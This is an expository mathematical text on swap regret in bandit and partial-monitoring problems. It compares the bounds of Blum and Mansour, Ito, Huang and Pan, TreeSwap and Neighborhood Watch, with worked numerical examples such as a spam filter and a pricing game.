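$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\bigl[u_t(\phi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\sum_i\sum_{t:\,j_t=i}\bigl[u_t(\phi(i))-u_t(a_t)\bigr].$$

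The inner sum on the right covers the rounds in which the agent followed learner $i$. It compares the actions drawn from that learner's proposals with the single action $\phi(i)$, so it is at most the learner's external regret. If the agent follows learner $i$ in $T_i$ rounds, the total is at most the average of $\sum_i r(T_i)$.

The numbers $T_i$ add up to T, and the remaining question is which division of the rounds is worst. If $r$ is concave, meaning that each extra round adds no more to the bound than the one before, an equal division is the worst:

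$$\sum_i r(T_i)\le N\,r(T/N).$$

For example, if $r(T)=\sqrt T$ and two learners split 100 rounds, their bounds add up to 14.1 when each gets 50 rounds, 12.6 when they get 90 and 10, and 10 when one gets them all.

Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck found a bandit algorithm in 2009 with external regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$, without the logarithmic factor of Exp3. With $r(T)=c\sqrt{NT}$ for some constant $c$, the swap regret is at most

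$$N\cdot c\sqrt{N\cdot\frac TN}=cN\sqrt T.$$

With Exp3 as the learner, the bound is of order $N\sqrt{T\log N}$, the same as Stoltz's. For ten actions and a million rounds, adding up Exp3's full bound of about 12,600 for all ten learners would give 126,000. Counting only each learner's share of 100,000 rounds gives about 39,900. Both figures ignore the fact that Exp3's setting λ depends on the length of the run, and nobody knows in advance how often the agent will follow a given learner. A learner can guess a length and restart with double the guess when it runs out. Blum and Mansour note in their textbook chapter that this remedy increases the bound by only a constant factor.

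Ito's version also needs less computation per round, because it updates one learner instead of N. With Exp3 learners, the total is still on the order of N² steps in both versions. Each update takes only about N steps, so updating all N learners takes about N², and both versions must also compute a stationary distribution, which takes about N². With learners whose updates each take far more than N² steps, Ito's version is almost N times as fast.

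### Bounds that hold for the actions actually played

Ito's derivation uses the fact that the action played and the learner followed have the same distribution. This makes them interchangeable on average for a replacement rule fixed in advance, but not in each run. In the two-action example they differ in 40% of rounds, and the best rule chosen after the run can exploit how those rounds turned out. Ito's bound therefore has the maximum over rules outside the expectation, as do Blum and Mansour's and Stoltz's.

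Huang and Pan (2023), in *A Near-optimal High-probability Swap-regret Upper Bound for Multi-agent Bandits*, bound the stronger quantity, with the maximum inside. One motivating problem is congestion in computer networks, where each machine picks a transmission rate without seeing what the others do. The machines react to one another, so each faces an adaptive adversary, and the correlated equilibrium they might reach concerns the rates they actually used.

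Huang and Pan's algorithm divides the feedback among learners as Blum and Mansour's does, but its learners are copies of Exp3-IX, in which Neu replaced uniform play with slightly biased loss estimates. Neu's high-probability guarantee for each learner isn't enough, because the learners' external regrets add up to the agent's swap regret only on average. The payoffs also depend on what the other agents do in the same round, so they aren't settled before the agent acts. Huang and Pan therefore analyse the random errors of all N learners together.

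Huang and Pan prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the swap regret on the actions played is of order at most $N\sqrt{T\log(N/\delta)}$. With ten actions, reducing $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this expression by only 41%. By averaging over all levels of $\delta$, they also bound the expected regret, with the best rule chosen separately for each run, at order $N\sqrt{T\log N}$. They report an intermediate result by Chi Jin and colleagues from 2022, in which the best rule is also chosen after the run, but regret is measured on the agent's distributions instead of the actions it draws.

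| Algorithm | Swap regret, up to a constant | Running time | Learners it can use | Maximum over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour | $N\sqrt{NT\log N}$ | Polynomial in N | Bandit algorithms that tolerate feedback from another distribution | Outside the expectation |
| Stoltz | $N\sqrt{T\log N}$ | Exponential in N | Not built from N learners | Outside the expectation |
| Ito | $N\sqrt T$ | Polynomial in N | Any bandit algorithm with a concave regret bound | Outside the expectation |
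| Huang and Pan | $N\sqrt{T\log N}$ | Polynomial in N | Exp3-IX | Inside the expectation |

Huang and Pan suggest that a bound with the maximum outside is enough against oblivious adversaries, though not against adaptive ones. This is true of external regret, because the best single action against an oblivious adversary is the same in every run. The earlier coin-toss examples show that it is false for swap regret, so their stronger bound is useful against oblivious adversaries too.

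### When there are too many actions for N learners

All four bounds grow at least in proportion to N, which is enormous in many problems where each action is a combination of elements. For example, a shop that displays 5 of its 50 products has 2,118,760 possible displays. Even with a constant of 1, $N\sqrt T$ falls below T only after about 4.5 trillion rounds, and the agent would need more than two million learners. Dagan and colleagues have a bandit algorithm that updates rarely and needs fewer rounds when N is large and the target regret per round is fixed.

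Two recent papers exploit structure in the problem to avoid this. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) assumes that the worthwhile actions form a small set of size $r$, which the agent doesn't know beforehand. Its algorithm keeps a growing guess of this set and runs a method such as Blum and Mansour's only on the actions in the guess. The swap regret over all $N$ actions is then of order $\sqrt{Tr^3\log r}$. For a million actions of which ten are worthwhile, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ falls from about 3,700 to about 48. But the algorithm needs full information, because it uses the losses of all actions in every round.

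Kontogiannis and colleagues study bandit feedback in a setting where each action is a choice of up to $m$ of $d$ elements. The action's payoff is the sum of its elements' rewards, and the agent sees only that sum. Their algorithm replaces the N learners with a small group of learners that update at different intervals, and the agent follows each with equal probability.

The agent estimates the rewards of the $d$ elements instead of the payoffs of all N combinations. Let $M$ be a list of ones and zeros marking the elements it chose, and $r$ the payoff it received. The estimate is

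$$\hat R=r\,\Sigma^{+}M,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}\,[MM^{\top}].$$

The matrix Σ records how often the agent's distribution includes each element and each pair of elements, and $\Sigma^{+}$ is its inverse, or its pseudoinverse if it has none. If every action consists of a single element, the formula reduces to ordinary importance weighting. All the learners receive the same estimates, which are based on the agent's combined distribution, so each learner gets feedback on actions that its own proposals didn't generate. This is the same mismatch as in Blum and Mansour. The standard proof of low external regret doesn't cover it, and much of the paper's analysis is about controlling the resulting errors.

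The swap regret is of order $T\log(d\log T)/\log T$, with no factor of N. The computation per round is also manageable for many problems, including shortest paths and spanning trees. But the bound on regret per round falls slowly. With $d = 50$ elements and the constant left out, it is about 0.47 after a million rounds and 0.26 after a trillion.

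## How many more rounds does the missing information cost?

The bounds above limit an agent's total regret after T rounds. To see how many more rounds the agent needs when information is missing, we can convert each bound into the number of rounds needed to bring average regret per round down to a target ε. For example, if total regret is at most $\sqrt{NT}$, average regret is at most ε after N/ε² rounds. The table lists the number of rounds for the best known rates, leaving out constants.

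| Regret | Feedback | Total regret | Rounds to reach ε | N = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | Full information | $\sqrt{T\log N}$ | $\log N/ε^2$ | 460 |
| External | Bandit | $\sqrt{NT}$ | $N/ε^2$ | 10,000 |
| Swap | Full information | $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ | $N\log N/ε^2$ | 46,000 |
| Swap | Bandit | from $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ to $N\sqrt T$ | from $N\log N/ε^2$ to $N^2/ε^2$ | 46,000 to 1,000,000 |

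For external regret, and for swap regret with full information, the upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors. For swap regret with bandit feedback, Ito gives both the best known lower bound and the $N\sqrt T$ algorithm described earlier, but the algorithm's regret bound exceeds the lower bound by more than a constant factor.

For external regret, going from full information to bandit feedback multiplies the number of rounds needed by N/log N, or about 22. For swap regret, the factor is between 1 and the same N/log N, but its exact value is unknown.

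The figure of one million comes from Ito's bound. Huang and Pan's bound, which covers the stronger kind of regret, has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$ and gives 4.6 million rounds.

Missing information adds more rounds if the agent is penalized each time it changes its action. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) gives the rates for external regret, which stays at $\sqrt{T\log N}$ with full information but rises to $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ with bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. With bandit feedback, the hundred-action agent then needs about 100,000 rounds, instead of 10,000 without the penalty, because it can't explore without switching.

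All these rates assume the worst environment. Games can be much easier when all players run the same well-designed algorithm, because each player's opponents then change their play slowly. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, report that bounds on total swap regret in this setting have improved from logarithmic in T to independent of T. With a bound independent of T, halving ε doubles the number of rounds instead of quadrupling it. These results assume full information, and the bounds are still polynomial in N.

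### Why swap regret is slow even with full information

With full information, moving from external to swap regret multiplies the number of rounds needed by N. Blum and Mansour designed an environment that shows why, and Ito refined their analysis.

Half of the actions in this environment have a loss of 0 or 1 in each round, decided by a separate fair coin toss for each action. The other half always have a loss of 0.5. All actions have the same average loss, and past losses don't help predict which action will do better next, so an agent that sees every action's loss is no better off than one that sees only the loss of the action it chose.

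Suppose there are 100 actions and the agent plays one of the fixed-loss actions for 46,000 rounds. Its total loss is 23,000. The 50 coin-toss actions also have totals near 23,000, but the lowest is about 240 below that by chance. The agent's swap regret is therefore about 240, or 0.005 per round.

If the agent instead plays each of the hundred actions 460 times, a replacement rule can swap each one for whichever coin-toss action was luckiest in those 460 rounds. The luckiest action is usually different each time, and its total loss is about 24 below the expected 230. Over all hundred actions, the swap regret is now about 2,400, or 0.05 per round.

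The agent would therefore do best by sticking to one action. To prevent this, the environment blocks any action the agent has chosen 8T/N times, setting that action's loss to 1 in every later round. It can block at most N/8 actions, so many fixed-loss actions always remain. An agent that plays blocked actions in at least T/16 rounds on average has a swap regret of at least T/32, because switching to a fixed-loss action would reduce its loss by 0.5 each time. An agent that plays them less often must spread its choices, and with probability at least 1/2 it plays at least N/16 actions at least T/(4N) times each.

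For an action played $n$ times, the luckiest substitute has a total loss below average by an amount of order $\sqrt{n\log N}$. With about N actions played about T/N times each, the swap regret is of order

$$N\sqrt{\frac TN\log N}=\sqrt{TN\log N}.$$

This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the luckiest substitute is itself blocked, in which case its loss is no longer a coin toss. Blum and Mansour allowed for the worst case, in which the environment has blocked the $N/8$ luckiest substitutes. The loss of the best remaining substitute is then only about $\sqrt n$ below average, which gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{TN}$.

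Ito recovered the logarithm by considering, for each action, the √N substitutes with the lowest losses. Even the worst of these has a loss below average by order $\sqrt{n\log N}$, so swapping reduces the loss as long as one of them is unblocked. Separate coin tosses determine each action's list of substitutes, so N/8 blocked actions are very unlikely to include the entire lists of many actions at once.

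Ito proved the bound for $N\ge 2^{64}$ and

$$4N\log N\;\le\;T\;\le\;\frac{N^{3/2}}{2^8\log N}.$$

The smallest case therefore has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ actions and between 3 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²⁴ rounds. Ito notes that a small change to the proof raises the upper limit on T to nearly N², and conjectures that a better analysis could remove the limit. The theorem's bound also has a leading constant of $2^{-11}$, so even at the smallest permitted T, the lower bound on average regret is only 0.00024.

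The 46,000 rounds for a hundred actions are thus an extrapolation of the rate, not a proved minimum. Blum and Mansour's weaker bound doesn't cover this case either, since it requires T to be at most $e^{N/288}/\sqrt N$, which is less than one round for N = 100. Swap regret is never below external regret, so the safest lower figure for a hundred actions under bandit feedback is the 10,000 rounds for external regret.

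Blocking depends on what the agent has already done, so this environment is an adaptive adversary. But according to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the known algorithms had guarantees for oblivious adversaries. Dagan and colleagues later proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$ against an oblivious adversary, though it is weaker by several powers of log N.

### The gap under bandit feedback

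We can't use the coin-toss environment to prove that swap regret falls more slowly with bandit feedback, because the agent has nothing to learn in it. To prove a higher lower bound, we would need an environment where some information is hidden from the agent.

Ito's algorithm, which splits the agent's task into N separate bandit problems, suggests how one might settle whether its bound of $N\sqrt T$ is the best possible. A proof that it is would have to give each action its own hidden best substitute and ensure that trials made for one action reveal little about the substitutes for the others. An algorithm that improves on the bound would have to use each trial for many actions at once. Ito suggested that the methods used to prove lower bounds on external regret might help.

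The gap still appears to be open in late 2026. Kontogiannis and colleagues listed $N\sqrt T$ among the best general bandit bounds in February, and Pollatos and Marchesi mention no improvement in their November review of recent work on swap regret. The gap widens with the number of actions, and with 10,000 actions the upper and lower figures differ by a factor of about 1,100. Dagan and colleagues used a different kind of algorithm to nearly close the gap for the case where ε stays fixed as N grows.

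### Learners that update at different speeds

The coin-toss environment causes high regret because each action's 460 rounds are a different random sample. If we score the agent's distributions instead of its draws, and the agent plays every action with probability 1/100 in every round, then each action counts equally in all 46,000 rounds. The same substitute then does best by chance for all hundred actions, and the regret falls to about 0.005 per round.

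This is an instance of a general fact. If an agent uses the same distribution $p$ in every round, then for any replacement rule $\phi$,

$$\sum_a p(a)\sum_t u_t(\phi(a))\;\le\;\max_b\sum_t u_t(b).$$

The left side is an average of the totals that fixed actions would have earned, so it can't exceed the largest of those totals. Swap regret is therefore at most external regret when the policy is fixed.

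But an agent that never changes its policy can't learn, so its external regret may be large. As a compromise, Dagan and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSwap, mixes learners that update at different speeds. Peng and Rubinstein independently found a similar method. TreeSwap takes an external-regret algorithm that reaches an average regret of ε after M updates and runs copies of it on $d$ levels for $M^d$ rounds.

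For example, with M = 10 and d = 3, the run has 1,000 rounds. The slowest learner updates every 100 rounds, the middle one updates every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and the fastest updates every round and restarts every 10. The agent's distribution in each round is the average of the three learners' distributions.

To see why this works, we number the levels from 0 (slowest) to $d-1$ (fastest). Let $R_i$ be the average reward of the learners on level $i$, and let $S_i$ be the average reward from playing the best fixed action in each period between restarts on that level. In the example, $S_1$ is the average reward from playing the best fixed action in each block of 100 rounds. The external-regret guarantee means $S_i-R_i\le ε$.

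A learner on level $i$ keeps its distribution fixed between updates, and the time between its updates is exactly the time between restarts one level down. Within such a period, no replacement rule can do better than the best fixed action, so the learner's swap regret is at most $S_{i+1}-R_i$. This splits into two parts:

$$S_{i+1}-R_i=(S_i-R_i)+(S_{i+1}-S_i).$$

The first part is at most ε. The second is the gain from using shorter blocks and choosing the best fixed action for each one. Over all $d$ levels, these gains add up to $S_d-S_0$, which is at most 1, so they average at most 1/d. The agent mixes the levels equally, so its swap regret is at most ε + 1/d.

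The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound, so TreeSwap works even with infinitely many actions, as long as some algorithm has low external regret on them. For N actions, setting M to about log N/ε² and d to about 1/ε gives $(\log N/ε^2)^{O(1/ε)}$ rounds.

With N = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, TreeSwap needs about 4 × 10²⁶ rounds, compared with 46,000 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm. At this ε, TreeSwap needs fewer rounds only when N exceeds about 10³⁵. N can be that large if each action is a complete plan, since a plan made up of 117 yes-or-no decisions has more than 10³⁵ possible versions.

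Some exponential growth in 1/ε is unavoidable when N is large. Dagan and colleagues show this with an environment based on a binary tree with one leaf for each round. In every round, the environment gives a reward of 1 to a single action, picked at random from the nodes on the path from the root to the current leaf, favouring nodes further down. A node near the root stays on the path for a long time, but during each half of that time, the node just below it earns slightly more, so whichever node the agent plays, it would have done better with the next one down.

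The agent could cancel this regret by playing the same node in the second half, when the node that had done better no longer earns anything. To prevent this, the environment gives each node two actions and tosses a coin halfway through to decide whether to move the node's rewards from one action to the other.

Dagan and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a number of rounds exponential in $ε^{-1/6}$, or in $ε^{-1/3}$ against an adaptive adversary, unless N is small enough for the older algorithms to be faster. The upper and lower bounds are both exponential in a power of 1/ε, and *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes them as nearly matching, but the powers differ a great deal. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 10 in the upper bound and about 2 in the lower bounds.

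### The same method with bandit feedback

BanditTreeSwap is Dagan and colleagues' version of TreeSwap for agents that see only their own payoffs. In each round, the agent picks one of the $d$ levels at random, draws an action from the distribution of the current learner on that level, and stores the payoff for that learner. Each learner keeps its distribution for at least $N$ rounds before it updates, so it collects at least about $N/d$ payoffs. It uses these to estimate the utilities of all actions with a variant of Exp3-IX.

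About N rounds of bandit feedback thus replace one round of full information, and the total is

$$N\cdot\left(\frac{\log N}{ε}\right)^{O(1/ε)}$$

rounds. The theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, though Dagan and colleagues expect the method to extend to adaptive ones. It scores the actions actually drawn and allows the best replacement rule for each run, so it covers a stronger kind of regret than Ito's bound.

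If ε is constant, the number of rounds needed with bandit feedback grows as N times a power of log N. Any agent scored on its draws needs about N rounds even with full information, so the missing information multiplies the number of rounds by only a power of log N. The gap is much larger for external regret, where an agent needs about log N rounds with full information and about N with bandit feedback.

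BanditTreeSwap's advantage disappears quickly as ε shrinks. If we take the exponent to be exactly 1/ε and ignore other constants, an agent with 1,000 actions and a target of 0.5 needs about 190,000 rounds, compared with 4 million for Ito's algorithm. With a target of 0.25, BanditTreeSwap is faster only if there are more than about 460,000 actions. With a target of 0.1, it is faster only with more than about 5 × 10²⁵ actions, and the agent would need even more rounds than it has actions. In their proof, Dagan and colleagues switch to an older algorithm, which needs about $N^2\log N/ε^2$ rounds, once ε falls below about 1/log N, or about 0.22 for a hundred actions.

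### When actions are combinations

Without further assumptions, BanditTreeSwap and every other bandit algorithm still need at least $N$ rounds, because the $\sqrt{NT}$ lower bound on external regret also applies to swap regret. An agent can avoid this in the combinatorial problems described earlier, where each action is a choice from $d$ elements, because trying one combination reveals something about all the others that share elements with it.

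Using this structure greatly reduces the number of rounds needed to reach low external regret. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) puts the best possible rate at order $\sqrt{dT\log N}$ when every action contains the same number of elements. The shop that displays 5 of its 50 products needs about 73,000 rounds to reduce its external regret to 0.1 per round, compared with about 212 million if it ignores the structure.

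For swap regret, Kontogiannis and colleagues' bound of order $T\log(d\log T)/\log T$ also has no factor of N, but the regret per round falls much more slowly. If we leave out the constant in this bound, the shop would need about 10³⁶ rounds to reach 0.1. Ito's general algorithm, which ignores the structure, would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁴. For this target, Kontogiannis and colleagues' bound is better only when N exceeds roughly 10¹⁸, for example when each action consists of 32 elements chosen from 64.

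Kontogiannis and colleagues stress a different comparison. When T is only polynomial in $d$ and in $m$, the number of elements chosen, the general bounds are larger than T and so guarantee nothing, while their bound grows more slowly than T. This is a theoretical advance, but their theorem has a constant of 45, and with $d=50$ the bound doesn't fall below T until roughly 10²⁰⁰ rounds. The theorem shows that swap regret can vanish without a factor of N, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for a real shop.

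The algorithm combines learners that update at different speeds, as TreeSwap does, with the estimate $\hat R=r\,\Sigma^{+}M$ described earlier. This estimate works only if the agent explores every direction, meaning every weighted combination of elements whose value matters. For example, a shop that always displays two products together learns what they earn as a pair but not how much each contributes. Suppose it shows just one of the two, chosen at random, in one round out of a thousand, and both in the others. The shop can learn the difference between the products only from those rare rounds, and in each of them the estimated rewards are about 1,000 times the payoff in size, positive for the product shown and negative for the other.

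In the analysis of Exp3, such large estimates did little harm because the agent rarely acted on them. The same is true of ordinary combinatorial bandit algorithms, whose analysis depends on the quantity $\mathbb E[M^{\top}\Sigma^{+}M]$. This is never more than $d$, however rarely the agent explores some directions. But in Kontogiannis and colleagues' algorithm, each learner uses estimates based on the combined distribution of all the learners. A learner may often propose an action that the agent rarely plays, so the rarity no longer cancels out. The analysis then depends on

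$$\mathbb E[M^{\top}(\Sigma^{+})^2M]\;\le\;\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, measures how well the agent explores the direction it explores least. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero, the bound is useless.

Each learner therefore explores with a small probability, choosing uniformly at random among $d$ actions that form an approximate barycentric spanner. This means that every other action is a weighted sum of these $d$ actions, with weights between −2 and 2. Playing only these actions would make $\lambda_{\min}$ at least $1/(4d^3)$, which is 1/500,000 for 50 elements.

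Choosing uniformly among all $N$ actions could take many more rounds. In a road network, a road may belong to only a tiny fraction of the possible routes, so an agent that picks routes at random might need a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to learn about it.

Bandit feedback isn't the main reason swap regret declines slowly. Pollatos and Marchesi give the corresponding full-information bound for large action sets as order $T\log\log(NT)/\log T$. For the shop after a million rounds, again leaving out constants, this is 0.24 per round, compared with 0.47 for the bandit bound.

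A lower bound points the same way. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, studied games such as poker, in which a strategy specifies a move for every situation the player might face. For a game tree with $s$ end points, they proved that some oblivious adversary forces every learner to play at least

$$\exp\bigl(\Omega(\min\{s^{1/14},\,ε^{-1/6}\})\bigr)$$

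rounds to reach a swap regret of ε, even with full information and unlimited computation. External regret needs only about $s/ε^2$ rounds.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues adapts the binary-tree environment of Dagan and colleagues. That environment rewards one action at a time, but in these games similar strategies must earn similar payoffs. They therefore represent the actions by random strategies that are nearly at right angles to one another, so that rewarding one strategy gives almost no reward to the others.

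Kontogiannis and colleagues apply this result to combinatorial bandits. For T up to $\exp(\Omega(d^{1/14}))$, there are problems in which every algorithm has swap regret of order at least $T/\log^6T$. In that range, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $T^p$ with $p$ below 1 and only a polylogarithmic dependence on N, so their bound is close to the best possible. But the range is narrow. If the unspecified constant is 1, $d$ must be 10¹⁴ for the range to reach 22,000 rounds, so a much faster algorithm may still exist for problems of ordinary size.

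## What can be guaranteed when the agent does not see even its own payoff?

So far the agent has always seen its own payoff, but in many problems it doesn't. A spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder gets no feedback on whether the message was spam unless somebody labels the message. In partial monitoring, which covers such cases, the agent sees a signal after each round that may or may not reveal its payoff.

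*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes such a problem with two matrices. Both have a row for each action and a column for each possible outcome. The loss matrix L gives the agent's loss for each combination, and the signal matrix H gives the symbol the agent sees. The agent knows both matrices beforehand. In each round it picks a row, the environment picks a column, and the agent sees the corresponding entry of H but neither the column nor the entry of L.

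Bandit feedback is the case H = L, where the signal is the loss itself. With full information, every row of H has a different symbol for each outcome, so the agent can identify the outcome and look up the loss of every action.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simplified spam filter as their example. The agent can file a message as spam, keep it, or admit that it doesn't know. We can think of the third action as asking the user, at a price $c$:

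| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Ask | $c$ | $c$ | "spam" | "not spam" |

The agent learns whether a guess would have been right only when it pays to ask.

### How often to ask

Suppose the agent loses 0.8 each time it asks a question, and it asks in a random fraction $q$ of the rounds and guesses in the others. Over $T$ rounds, it loses on the order of $qT$ by asking.

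The guesses are based on about $qT$ answers. If those were the only rounds, a good full-information algorithm would have regret of order $\sqrt{qT}$. But each answered round stands for about $1/q$ rounds in which the agent guesses in the same way, so the regret from guessing is of order $\sqrt{qT}/q=\sqrt{T/q}$. The total is about

$$qT+\sqrt{T/q}.$$

The two terms both equal $T^{2/3}$ when $q=T^{-1/3}$. In a million rounds, the agent should therefore ask 10,000 times, and the questions and the guesses each add about 10,000 to the regret, ignoring constants. With 1,000 questions, the guesses would add about 32,000. With 100,000 questions, the guesses would add about 3,200, but the questions would add 100,000.

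A cleverer schedule can't improve on this rate. Suppose the share of spam is either 50.5% or 49.5%, so that one guess is better than the other by 0.01 per round. As in the earlier bandit problem with this gap, the agent needs about 10,000 observations to tell which guess is better, and without them it risks losing 10,000 over a million rounds. In the bandit problem, the agent lost only about 100 in total by making these observations. Here it loses about 0.3 more per question than it would with the better guess, however small the gap, so it loses about 3,000 over 10,000 questions. The $T^{2/3}$ rate for agents that are penalized for switching actions has a similar cause, since they also lose a fixed amount when they explore.

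Bartók and colleagues report that Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz showed in 2006 that an existing algorithm has external regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in every game where sublinear regret is possible. The three also showed that no algorithm does better in a version of the asking game.

Asking also adds to swap regret, because it is an action with its own term in the sum. In the rounds where the agent asked, the better of the two guesses would have been wrong at most half the time. Replacing "ask" with that guess therefore gains an average of at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per question, or 3,000 over 10,000 questions.

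### Neighbouring actions

The loss $c$ from asking a question affects how fast regret grows with $T$, as well as the constant factor. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that the best possible regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if $c$ is above 1/2, and of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if $c$ is positive and at most 1/2. If $c$ is zero, the agent can always ask and have no regret.

Let $s$ be the share of spam. Filing everything loses $1-s$ per round, keeping everything loses $s$, and asking loses $c$. If $c=0.3$, keeping is best when $s$ is below 0.3, asking is best between 0.3 and 0.7, and filing is best above 0.7. An agent that is unsure whether to keep or to ask must be near $s=0.3$, where asking loses about as much as keeping. It can then ask as often as it needs to with little extra loss, just as a bandit algorithm loses little by trying an action that is nearly the best.

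When asking incurs a loss of 0.8, it is never the best action. Choosing between filing and keeping is hard near $s=1/2$, where asking incurs 0.3 more loss than either.

The general theory works the same way with more outcomes. An action's cell is the set of outcome frequencies for which that action is best, and two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border. When asking has a loss of 0.3, it is a neighbour of both keeping and filing, which aren't neighbours of each other. When asking has a loss of 0.8, it is never best and so has no cell, and keeping and filing are neighbours.

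To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, the agent has to estimate the difference between their losses. It can do this if there are weights $v$, one for each action and signal, such that

$$\sum_d v\bigl(d,H(d,j)\bigr)=L(a,j)-L(b,j)\quad\text{for every outcome } j.$$

The agent then applies importance weighting to the weight of the signal it sees. In the spam filter, the loss from filing minus the loss from keeping is −1 for spam and +1 for other messages, so the answer "spam" has weight −1, "not spam" has weight +1, and all other signals have weight 0.

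A game is globally observable if suitable weights exist for every pair of neighbours. It is locally observable if each pair has suitable weights that are zero except on the two neighbours and any action that ties with them along their whole border. The spam filter is always globally observable, but at a price of 0.8 it isn't locally observable, because the agent can compare filing with keeping only by playing a third, worse action.

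These conditions determine how the best possible external regret grows:

| External regret | Condition | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | One action is best whatever happens | Questions are free |
| $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | Locally observable | $0<c\le 1/2$ |
| $T^{2/3}$ | Globally but not locally observable | $c>1/2$ |
| T | Not globally observable | The agent can't ask |

Some papers list the lowest rate as constant instead of zero. No finite game has a rate between these, such as $T^{0.6}$.

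A pricing problem from Bartók and colleagues shows that a problem can be in the $T^{2/3}$ class even if most of the agent's actions give an informative signal. A seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3 to a buyer with a secret maximum of 1, 2 or 3, and sees only whether the buyer accepts. If the price is too high, the seller's loss is a constant, say 1. Otherwise, the loss is the extra amount the buyer would have paid.

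Suppose two-thirds of buyers would pay at most 1 and the rest up to 3. Prices 1 and 3 then both lose 2/3 per round on average, and price 2 loses 1. If some of the low buyers would pay 2 instead, price 3 is better than price 1, but sales at both prices stay the same. The seller can find out only by trying price 2, which loses 1/3 more on average each time.

The agent only needs to estimate differences between losses. If the loss from a missed sale were the most the buyer would have paid, the seller still wouldn't see its losses, but the difference in loss between two prices would equal the difference in revenue. The seller can measure that difference by trying just those two prices, so its regret could fall to order √T.

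### Actions that are best only on a border

Bartók and colleagues proved this classification for environments that draw outcomes at random from a fixed distribution. For oblivious adversaries, they had to exclude degenerate games, such as the spam filter where asking incurs a loss of exactly 1/2. Asking is then best only at $s=1/2$, where filing and keeping are just as good. Such an action is never the only best one, but the agent may need its signals.

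Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for oblivious adversaries by including these games. When asking incurs a loss of 1/2, it has the same expected loss as tossing a coin between filing and keeping, whatever the message is. If the agent was going to file with probability 0.3 and keep with probability 0.7, it can move 0.1 from each to asking without changing its expected loss. Their algorithm moves probability this way every round. Asking at a small fixed rate would not achieve √T regret, because the agent must ask more often when it is less sure which guess to make.

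Their theorem concerns external regret, and its constant depends on the two matrices. This constant can be very large even in a game with few actions, so the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how many rounds a particular agent needs.

### Neighborhood Watch

*No Internal Regret via Neighborhood Watch* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2011) gives an algorithm for locally observable games that achieves √T regret and also controls swap regret. The algorithm works like Ito's later bandit algorithm, except that the learner for each action may propose only that action and its neighbours.

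Such an agent can't miss a better action further away, because if no neighbour of $a$ would have been better in the rounds in which it played $a$, then no action would have been. Suppose $a$ wasn't the best action for the outcomes in those rounds. Then a straight line from the middle of $a$'s cell to the actual outcome frequencies leaves the cell across a border with some neighbour $b$. The difference between the losses of $a$ and $b$ changes linearly along the line and is zero at the border, so $b$ is better than $a$ beyond the border.

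Regret against neighbouring actions can be smaller than regret against all actions, although Foster and Rakhlin state that the two are equal. In the spam filter example, suppose asking incurs a loss of 0.3 and the agent keeps every message when all of them are spam. Switching to asking, the neighbour of keeping, would gain 0.7 per round, while switching to filing would gain 1.

In Lattimore and Szepesvári's corrected version, the regret against all actions may be larger by a factor that depends on the game. For this spam filter, the factor is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They also found that the earlier proof had exchanged an expectation and a maximum when passing from neighbours to all actions. Their proof avoids this and gives a bound that holds with high probability.

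The learners compare neighbours using the weights $v$. For the learner that belongs to keeping, the loss from asking minus the loss from keeping is −0.7 for spam and 0.3 for other messages. Keeping a message gives no useful signal, so the learner must estimate this difference from answers alone. Suppose it proposes asking with probability 0.05 and the agent follows it. If the agent asks and is told "spam", the estimate is −0.7/0.05 = −14. If the agent keeps the message, the estimate is 0. The estimate for spam therefore averages −0.7, the true difference.

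The learner for asking has an easier task. It needs the payoffs that filing and keeping would have earned in the rounds where the agent asked, and every answer reveals them, so it doesn't have to divide by a small probability.

In general, both actions' signals contribute to the estimate. The learner for action $i$ collects the weight of $i$'s signal whenever the agent plays $i$, whichever learner the agent was following. It collects the weight of a neighbour $j$'s signal, divided by $q_i(j)$, only when the agent follows learner $i$ and plays $j$. For the two parts to add up to a loss difference, they must count equally. They do because $p=pQ$, which Foster and Rakhlin call the flow condition, makes the agent play action $i$ as often as it follows learner $i$. The estimate is then right on average:

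$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{estimate}]=p(i)\,\bigl(L(j,\text{outcome})-L(i,\text{outcome})\bigr).$$

With these estimates, the expected regret against neighbours is at most

$$4N\bar v\sqrt{6T\log N},$$

where $\bar v$ is the largest weight in absolute value. Foster and Rakhlin define internal regret by replacing one action, but their proof adds up the regrets of all N learners. The bound therefore also covers replacing every action at once with a neighbour, by a rule fixed in advance. Multiplying it by the game's factor gives a bound on swap regret, with the maximum outside the expectation.

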